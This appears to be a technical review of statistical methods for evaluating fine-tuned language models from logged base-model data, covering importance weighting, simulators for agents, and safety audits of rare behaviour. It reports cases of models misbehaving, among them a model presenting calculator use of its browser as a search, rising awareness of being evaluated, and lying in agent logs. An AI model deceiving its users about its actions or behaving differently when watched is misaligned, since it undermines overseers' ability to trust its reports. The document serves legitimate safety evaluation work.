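A separate model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. OTROPE then chooses weights on the old responses to match them to the new ones at the lowest total distance, which is an optimal transport problem. Because the weights are free to vary, in the simplest version each new response's share of the weight goes to the nearest old one. In practice, OTROPE spreads each share over several neighbours. The estimate has the doubly robust form and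 applies these weights to the gap between human and automatic ratings.

Xiang and colleagues used human preferences from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often a model's answers beat those of a pool of opponents. For automatic judging, they used a combination of small models, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The table gives the average error over ten runs.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
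|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Old corrections, unweighted | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 |

The importance weights in this comparison were estimates from a classifier trained to tell old responses from new ones, because the models' probabilities were unavailable. The results therefore support using OTROPE for models behind closed interfaces, but they don't show how it compares with methods that use exact weights. OTROPE's advantage also varied. With 800 rated responses and majority voting among the judges, its error was 0.083, compared with 0.091 for the doubly robust estimate, a small difference relative to the variation between runs. With a cruder embedding based on word counts, the doubly robust estimate was slightly better in one of four comparisons and tied in another.

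Both the judges and the matched human ratings seem to be necessary. On a different benchmark, with 1,600 rated responses, the error was 0.256 with the judges alone, 0.258 with the matched human ratings alone, and 0.071 with both.

The method assumes that the judges' errors change smoothly with position in the embedding, and that every region where the new model's responses fall contains some old responses. Requiring overlap in meaning rather than exact text is a much weaker condition. But if tuning produces answers unlike any logged response, the method still applies the correction from the nearest old response, however far away it is. Precision also improves slowly when the embedding has many dimensions. The theory has an error term that shrinks like n^(−1/d) for n responses in d dimensions, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many responses.

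### Agents and simulated environments

Reweighting is harder with logs from agents. A run may contain dozens of actions, and its weight depends on all of them. One log often mixes runs from several model versions whose probabilities nobody recorded. If a new agent takes a different action, the logged replies to the old action no longer show what would have happened next.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the weights with ADWM, a simulator that learns the environment from the log. ADWM represents each observation, such as a web page, as a list of numbers. Given the history and the agent's latest action, a diffusion model produces the next observation by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. An adapter converts the result into a form the agent can read, the agent chooses its next action,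 and the cycle repeats. Other components predict the reward and when the run ends. The estimate is the average predicted reward over many simulated runs.

Liu and colleagues' tests include fine-tuned versions of the logging model as targets, which the Chatbot Arena study lacked. They used these targets in HotpotQA, where agents search for answers to multi-step questions, and ScienceWorld, a text-based science laboratory. They made each target into five agents by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They then compared the agents' estimated order with their true order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal. At 50% random actions, log-weights reached a magnitude of 24 nats in HotpotQA and 18 in ScienceWorld. Part of that magnitude comes from the random actions, so these figures don't measure the effect of tuning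 alone.

Over six comparisons, the average correlation was 0.82 for the simulator, 0.48 for self-normalised weights, −0.15 for doubly robust estimates and −0.61 for ordinary weights. But for the two fine-tuned targets, self-normalised weights matched the simulator in HotpotQA (both 0.90) and beat it in ScienceWorld (0.97 against 0.82). Liu and colleagues consider these scores an artifact of computer arithmetic, in which weights too small to represent become ties. Their explanation is supported by the result when they pooled ten agents from two tuned HotpotQA models, where the correlation fell to 0.13 for the weights but was 0.81 for the simulator.

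Five agents are very few for a rank correlation. In one comparison on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the correlation's 95% interval runs from −0.91 to 1. Ordering agents by how randomly they act is also easier than comparing two competent ones, and the estimated rewards can be wrong even when the order is correct.

The simulator's theory also has a flaw. Liu and colleagues start from the correct weight, the new agent's probabilities divided by the old agent's, but drop the division because the old probabilities are often unknown. This makes the result inexact even when the model of the logged data is perfect, contrary to their claim. For example, if the old agent chooses between two actions 90–10 and the new one 10–90, multiplying the probabilities and rescaling gives 50–50 instead of 10–90. In the simulation the new agent chooses its own actions, so the flaw affects only the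 environment's replies. It steers them towards situations in which the agent gives its later actions high probability, although a real environment's reply to an action doesn't depend on who took it. The steering helped in one test, where removing it cut the rank correlation on a simulated shopping site from 0.90 to 0.30. It is still unclear whether the steering makes absolute estimates too high or too low.

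### Weights on a few coarse choices

Weights are much more stable when they apply to a choice among a few options. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied a health coach built on a language model. At each turn, the system chose one of four tool options (none, web search, running code or email) and either a concise or a detailed style. Seven students used it for 350 turns and rated 280 of them.

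The evaluators wanted to compare rules for making these choices, such as always using a tool or never using one, while the language model that wrote the text stayed the same. The probability of a turn is then the probability of the choice times the probability of the text given the choice. The second factor is identical under the old and new rules and cancels:

w = new probability of the choice / old probability of the choice

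The length of the text no longer matters. If the old system gives each of the eight combinations a probability of at least 5%, no weight can exceed 20, and ESS/n for single turns is at least 5%. Ozolcer and Bae capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of turns.

The weights could have been wrong even though few were clipped. The system hadn't recorded its choice probabilities, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them with classifiers. The estimated probabilities for the choice of tool were off by about 16 percentage points on average. A classifier that never predicts a very small probability also never produces a very large weight that would need clipping. The resulting scores were also too imprecise to support strong conclusions. Always using a tool scored 0.30 on a combined measure, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.52, and never using one scored 0.04, with an interval from −0.05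 to 0.20. Ozolcer and Bae evaluated each turn separately and did not claim to measure how a choice affects the rest of a conversation.

Fine-tuning usually prevents the cancellation because it changes the text as well as the choices. Weighting only the choice of tool would estimate the performance of a hybrid in which the tuned model chooses the tools and the base model writes the answers. That estimate can still be informative when tuning mainly changed an agent's decisions, or when the developer wants to know how much of an improvement came from those decisions.

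### Reusing the judge's calibration

The method that ranked 94% of pairs correctly also uses old data, but it doesn't weight the data, so it doesn't need the models' probabilities. The evaluator uses ratings of logged responses to fit a curve f that converts the cheap judge's scores into expected ratings. The fit can also adjust for length, because judges often favour long answers. The tuned model then writes fresh responses, the judge scores them, and the evaluator converts the scores with f and averages the results to get the estimate.

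The error of this estimate, apart from sampling noise, is the average gap between true and predicted ratings on the tuned model's responses:

E1[rating] − E1[f] = E1[rating − f]

The old calibration is therefore valid for an average when this gap is zero, even if f is wrong for particular kinds of response. Landesberg and Narayan propose testing whether the gap is zero by collecting 50 to 200 expensive ratings of the new model's responses. In their benchmark, the copy, the new system prompt and the larger model passed. The misleading model failed clearly, with true ratings 0.31 lower than predicted. In a second experiment with programming problems, the calibration failed for a model that wrote deliberately faulty code. It also failed for GPT-4o mini, which was the judge and overrated its own programs by 0.065.

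Passing the test is modest evidence. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 100 ratings has a standard error of 0.02. The test would then usually miss a bias of 0.02, the size of the difference between models that Landesberg and Narayan wanted to detect. The calibration curve also has sampling error. With 1,000 prompts and 50 ratings, this error accounted for about 90% of the variance, and intervals that ignored it were far too narrow.

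The new ratings can correct the estimate as well as test the curve. Adding their average gap from the curve's predictions to the estimate removes the bias, whether or not the curve fails the test. Landesberg and Narayan mention this correction but prefer to recalibrate or to withhold the estimate. If the judge's scores explain half of the variance in ratings, the corrected estimate from 100 new ratings is about as precise as a plain average of 200. With the correction, a poor calibration makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The ratings used for the correction must be of the tuned model's responses, though. Xiang and colleagues show that using the old model's average gap instead leaves a bias equal to the difference between the two models' average gaps.

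That difference is likely to be largest when developers tuned the model to score well with the same judge. None of the Chatbot Arena targets were tuned this way. In the earlier example of a flawed judge, tuning raised the share of overrated answers from 1% to 50%. If the judge overrates each of them by 0.5, the flaw raises the base model's average by 0.005 and the tuned model's by 0.25. Fifty ratings of the tuned model's own answers would reveal the flaw.

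## Auditing a tuned model for rare behaviour with base-model samples

An average rating depends mostly on common responses, but a safety audit often measures how frequently a tuned model does something rare, such as giving dangerous instructions or lying about what it has done. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in testing can therefore happen many times in use. A developer who has thousands of graded base-model responses might hope to reweight them to estimate the tuned model's failure rate.

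### The argument for reusing base samples

The argument has five premises:

1. The base model can produce the behaviour.
2. It does so often enough for cases to appear in the sample.
3. The evaluator has the right probability for each response under both models.
4. The labels on the stored responses are correct and still apply to the tuned model.
5. The stored prompts resemble the ones the tuned model will receive.

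If all five hold, the weighted frequency of the behaviour estimates how often the tuned model will show it in deployment.

A base model may be unable to produce a behaviour because its sampler removed unlikely tokens, or because it never had the opportunity. For example, an agent can't misuse a web browser if it was sampled without access to one.

A behaviour can also be possible but too rare to appear in a sample. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. For many of these requests, a few hundred answers would probably have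 included no harmful ones.

Errors in the probabilities carry over to the estimated rate. In the Chatbot Arena test, the log-weights seemed to be off by about 1.2 nats per response. If such errors are normally distributed around zero, they multiply the estimate by exp(1.2²/2), or about 2, and a larger sample doesn't correct this.

Labelling errors matter more when the behaviour is rare. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses and the tuned model misbehaves in 0.01%, the estimate is about 11 times the true rate. Fresh samples from the tuned model have the same problem, but reusing labels from base-model samples adds another, because a label can depend on more than the text. For example, whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model had reason to believe, so the same sentence could be a mistake by the base model and a lie by the tuned one.

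The weights correct for a change in how a model responds to a given prompt, but not for a change in the prompts. Angell's team had another model paraphrase 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to elicit more harmful answers. Some paraphrases changed the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the paraphrase that raised it most.

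### The error in a rare-behaviour estimate

Suppose the behaviour has rate p0 in the base model and p1 in the tuned model, and score each response 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Among base responses that show it, the average weight is p1/p0. Dividing their weights by this average gives the ratio of the two models' probabilities among responses with the behaviour. These ratios average 1, and their mean square is 1 + χ². Here χ² is the chi-square divergence within the behaviour only, so it measures how differently the two models misbehave when they do. Therefore

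E0[w² f] = p0 × (p1/p0)² × (1 + χ²) = p1² (1 + χ²) / p0

The variance of the ordinary weighted estimate is this quantity minus p1², divided by n. Dividing by p1² and taking the square root gives the relative standard error:

from n base samples: √{[(1 + χ²)/p0 − 1] / n} ≈ √[(1 + χ²) / (n p0)]

from n fresh samples: √[(1/p1 − 1) / n] ≈ √[1 / (n p1)]

The approximations hold when the rates are small. For the same number of samples, base responses are more precise only if

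1 + χ² < p0/p1

The left side is never below 1, so base samples can do better than fresh responses only if tuning made the behaviour rarer. If a fresh response costs c times as much as a base response, the right side becomes c × p0/p1 when comparing the two at equal spending.

The base sample contains n p0 cases on average, and dividing this by 1 + χ² gives the effective number of cases. The score-specific ESS described earlier estimates this number. The overall ESS doesn't appear in the formula.

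### A suppressed behaviour and a created one

Suppose that safety training reduced a harmful behaviour from 20% of responses to 0.01%. A sample of 10,000 base-model responses contains about 2,000 cases, while 10,000 fresh responses from the tuned model contain one on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. If the two models misbehave in the same way, so that χ² is zero, the relative standard error is 2% with the base sample and 100% with the fresh one. An evaluator would need about 25 million fresh responses to match the base sample's precision.

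The base sample remains better until 1 + χ² reaches 2,000, which can happen with long responses. If the log-weights within the behaviour follow the normal formula and each token's probability typically changes by a tenth, 1 + χ² is 148 for 500 tokens, and the relative error is 27%. Under the same assumptions, 1 + χ² reaches 2,000 at about 760 tokens. If the token-level changes are twice as large, it reaches 2,000 at about 190 tokens.

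The base sample can be useful here even when the overall ESS is tiny. In an earlier example, an opening phrase that went from one in 10,000 answers to half of them reduced the population ESS to about four. If that phrase is a polite refusal, the answers that contain it score zero and don't affect the ordinary estimate. But if the whole base sample contains no such refusal, which happens 37% of the time, the self-normalised estimate of the harmful behaviour is twice the true rate. The ordinary estimate is therefore the right choice for this audit, provided the weights are exact.

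The estimate can still be wrong if the tuned model's few failures are of a kind that is rare in the base model. Safety training could eliminate straightforward compliance but leave cases where the model starts to refuse and then complies anyway. Suppose these make up half of the tuned model's failures but only one in 100,000 base responses. A sample of 10,000 base responses then has a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimate will be about half the true rate. The reported error will still be small, because the other 2,000 failures in the sample have similar weights.

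Now suppose tuning raises the rate of a behaviour from 0.001% to 1%. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 base responses contain no cases, so the estimate will probably be zero. If one case appears, its weight is about 1,000 and the estimate is 10%, ten times too high. A fresh sample of 10,000 responses from the tuned model contains about 100 cases and gives a relative error of 10%. Matching that precision would take about 10 million base responses, even with χ² at zero. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, 300 fresh responses are enough.

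### What finding no case implies

If none of 10,000 base responses shows the behaviour, the base model's rate is at most about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. This limit does not apply to the tuned model, whose rate equals the base rate times the average weight of the responses that show the behaviour. A sample with no such responses contains no information about their weights. The tuned model's rate could therefore be as high as 30% if those weights can reach 1,000, or 100% if they have no limit.

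Theory sometimes limits how large the weights can be. In best-of-16 sampling no weight exceeds 16, so the rate after tuning is at most 0.48%. For a KL-penalised optimum with rewards between 0 and 1, no weight exceeds exp(1/β). With a β of 0.1 that is about 22,000, which is too large to usefully bound the rate. Both limits assume that training produced the ideal model, which it often doesn't.

A known KL divergence helps less than one might expect. Grouping responses into those with and without the behaviour can't increase the divergence, so

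p1 ln(p1/p0) + (1 − p1) ln[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)] ≤ KL

With p0 at 0.03%, a divergence of 2 nats allows p1 to be as high as 32%. Even 0.1 nats allows almost 3%.

The earlier coverage check on 300 fresh responses doesn't help much either. If none has a weight above 1,000, p1 can still be as high as 31%, with up to 1% from responses above that weight and up to 30% from the rest. But grading those 300 responses and finding no case would show that p1 is at most about 1%, and the base sample wouldn't improve that bound.

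### Choosing the sampling model on purpose

The suppressed behaviour was easy to measure because the base model showed it often and in a similar way to the tuned model. Angell and colleagues deliberately create these conditions. For each tuned model, they build a version more prone to the behaviour, sample from it, and reweight the responses to the tuned model.

The best possible sampling model would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the tuned model does. The hit rate p0, the share of responses that are harmful, would then be 1 and χ² would be zero, so the exact error formula would give zero error. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, but it is the ideal to aim for. Pushing a model harder towards harmful responses raises the hit rate but also makes its responses less like the tuned model's, so the quantity to maximise is the hit rate divided by 1 + χ².

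Two adjustments limit the mismatch. An auditor can have the altered model write only the start of a response and let the tuned model finish it. Every later token has a ratio of 1, so the length of the rest doesn't affect the weight. The auditor can also blend the altered model's next-token probabilities with the tuned model's. If the tuned model contributes a share α of the blend, no token's ratio can exceed 1/α. With an α of one half and a handover after ten tokens, no weight can exceed 1,024. Angell and colleagues tried many combinations of these settings on a tenth of the requests, and for each tuned model kept the combination that came closest to the ideal distribution.

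They then compared estimates from 1,000 reweighted responses per request with estimates from 10,000 direct responses, and most agreed closely for all five models. Across their tests, reweighting matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 were enough to estimate rates of about one in 10,000. By the error formula, the method can tolerate considerable mismatch. If the altered model misbehaves half the time, 500 of its responses are as informative about a rate of one in 10,000 as 10,000 direct responses, as long as 1 + χ² is at most 250.

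A smaller test on two of the models covered flattery and made-up facts, with 20 ordinary but leading questions for each. Reweighting was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

The evidence is weaker for the lowest rates. When a request's true rate is one in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 direct responses usually contains no harmful answer, and the comparison left out requests with none. Any remaining request at that rate has a direct estimate of at least one in 10,000, at least ten times too high. The experiment therefore can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000, and some of the published ones are as low as five in a trillion. High estimates have better support. When the researchers drew 200 direct responses to the most harmful paraphrases, the frequencies of harmful answers agreed with the reweighted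 estimates.

The method requires access to the model's parameters and a reliable automatic judge. The experiments covered only single-turn requests and models that don't write out their reasoning before answering. Angell and colleagues also give formulas for reasoning models and conversations. In those cases, the importance weight is a longer product of ratios because it covers the reasoning or several turns, which makes a large χ² more likely.

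A stored base sample lacks most of these advantages. The evaluator can't raise its hit rate, reduce its mismatch or draw more responses to the prompts that turn out to matter. It resembles a sample from a well-chosen sampling model only by luck, for instance when the base model is a version from just before safety training. Even a well-chosen sampling model is designed around a known behaviour, so it helps little in finding one that nobody anticipated.

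### Estimating rates without observing a case

Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate rates so low that even a purpose-built search may find no case. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, they studied how often a random input makes a small language model choose a particular next token. They established the true rates, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, with about 4 billion runs per model and type of input, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Direct sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero at these rates, so it can't distinguish one in 10 billion from something far rarer.

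One group of methods searched for inputs likely to trigger the token and reweighted them. The other fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the region where the model would output the token. One of these extrapolation methods split each internal state into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which turned n observations into n² artificial ones. Reweighting was more accurate overall, but it tends to return zero if the search finds no triggering input. Extrapolation can give a positive estimate without any observed case because it adds an assumption, which in the splitting method is that the two parts are independent.

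*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaced the independence assumption with a series of intermediate thresholds. If a tenth of internal states pass the first threshold, and a tenth of those pass the next, six steps reach a rate of one in a million. At each step, the method discards the states that fall short, copies the others and varies the copies slightly. When the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the method beat recombination on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombination could score better because it tends to overestimate.

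That result matters for audits, where missing a danger may be worse than a false alarm. It also reveals a flaw in Wu and Hilton's score, which is undefined for an estimate of zero. They avoided the problem by adjusting each method's estimates using the known true rates, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero. Both studies cover only single tokens from small models, so they are far from measuring something like deception over a whole conversation.

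Jones and colleagues extrapolate across prompts instead. They measure the probability of a harmful output for each prompt, then fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they are sensitive to which ten prompts rank highest. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful text or keyword as a proxy for all the ways a model could cause the same harm. The reweighted estimates of Angell and colleagues could replace this proxy.

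### Intermediate checkpoints

Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during tuning. Responses from a later checkpoint are usually closer to the tuned model's. The error formula applies to these responses with the checkpoint's rate in place of p0.

For the suppressed behaviour, suppose that 1 + χ² is 1,000 for the base model. Its 2,000 cases then have an effective sample size of only two, and the relative error is 71%. A checkpoint that shows the behaviour in 1% of responses gives only 100 cases in 10,000, but if its 1 + χ² is 2, their effective sample size is 50 and the relative error is 14%. For the created behaviour, a checkpoint with a rate of 0.1% gives about ten cases, so sampling from it would almost certainly reveal the behaviour that the base sample missed. The resulting estimate would still be less precise than one from fresh responses, which contain ten times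 as many cases.

The rate of a behaviour can change a lot within a single training run. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, compares early and late checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run. The share of responses that showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. A sample of 10,000 early responses would contain about 200 such cases, enough to estimate the later rate to within about 7% of its value at best.

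Intermediate checkpoints help only if you sample responses from them. Multiplying the ratios between successive checkpoints gives the original weight, the tuned model's probability divided by the base model's, because the intermediate probabilities cancel.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, show how to combine samples from many stages. They studied how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. Instead of checkpoints, they used a series of distributions, each favouring difficult text more strongly than the last. This let them estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than 4.2 million direct samples could, with about as many generated tokens. Some of the lowest estimates changed by nearly their own size when they doubled the length of the runs, so these are probably reliable only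 to an order of magnitude. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as text gets closer to the rare behaviour, and Dorman and colleagues expect that behaviours with no partial signs would need a substitute score.

Their way of pooling samples carries over directly to checkpoints. If a share αk of the responses comes from model πk, each response gets the weight

w = π1 / (α0 π0 + α½ π½ + …)

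where π½ is an intermediate checkpoint. The pool can also include fresh responses from the tuned model. If these make up a tenth of it, no weight can exceed 10, because the denominator is at least a tenth of π1. A pool of 9,000 base and 1,000 fresh responses is therefore about as good as the 1,000 fresh ones alone in the worst case, and it can be much better. The evaluator has to score every response with every model in the pool, but this costs less than generating more text.

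### Replaying old prompts through the tuned model

Developers can also keep the old prompts and discard the old responses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes users' conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders measure the frequency of known ones. Because the replies are sampled from the new model, they need no importance weights. This removes the need for three of the five premises, but the labels and prompts still have to be right.

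OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models and reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 between predicted and actual rates. For GPT-5.4, the team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed its final predictions before looking at the outcomes. Overall, these predictions were no better than assuming each rate would match the previous model's. However, they were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and an auditor most needs to know about these changes.

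Replay can find behaviour that tuning created. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. In a retrospective test, the automated audit found this behaviour in GPT-5.1's replies to conversations from before its release. Reweighting the old replies would probably have missed it, because it was not a significant problem in earlier models. Its rate was harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2.

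To explain such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product, rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect replay system, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for any audit that reuses recent prompts, though a new product feature could change prompts much more. Tools are especially hard to reproduce because their results depend on files and websites that may have changed. In tests with coding agents, another model with access to the original run and the right version of the code simulated the tools, and a GPT-5.4 judge could hardly tell its results from real ones.

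Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public chat records as a substitute. With 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

Replay has the same difficulty with very rare behaviour as any direct sampling. With about 700,000 replies, the team could expect to notice new behaviours that occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, a rate that would produce 20 cases on average. OpenAI puts the lowest measurable rate at about one in 200,000 messages. A million replayed conversations have only a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest skewing the sample towards misbehaviour and correcting for it afterwards, which would again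 require importance weights. In that case, 10,000 responses would be as informative as 10 million direct ones if the skewed sample had a hit rate of 10% and a 1 + χ² of 1,000.

### Comparing the options

The table applies the error formula to both audits with 10,000 responses. All errors except those for fresh samples are lower bounds, because they assume that χ² is zero. The checkpoint shows the suppressed behaviour in 1% of its responses and the created one in 0.1%, and the purpose-built model misbehaves in half of its responses.

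| Source of responses | New responses needed | Error, suppressed behaviour (0.01%) | Error, created behaviour (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 2% | 316%, usually no case |
| Stored checkpoint | 0 | 10% | 32% |
| 9,000 base and 1,000 fresh | 1,000 | 2% | 32% |
| Tuned model, including replay | 10,000 | 100% | 10% |
| Purpose-built model | 10,000, plus trial runs | 1% | 1% |

Fresh responses are the obvious starting point for a behaviour that may be new. They are also easy to collect and grade for ordinary chat, where an automatic judge can handle thousands of replies. Stored samples are more attractive when each response is an agent run lasting hours or needs an expert to grade it. The mixed pool is then a sensible compromise, since even 1,000 fresh runs would almost certainly reveal a behaviour with a rate of 1%. The purpose-built model has the lowest errors in the table, but its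 advantage shrinks as χ² grows. When 1 + χ² is 250, its error is 22% in both audits, which is still much lower than the error from fresh sampling for the suppressed behaviour but higher for the created one.
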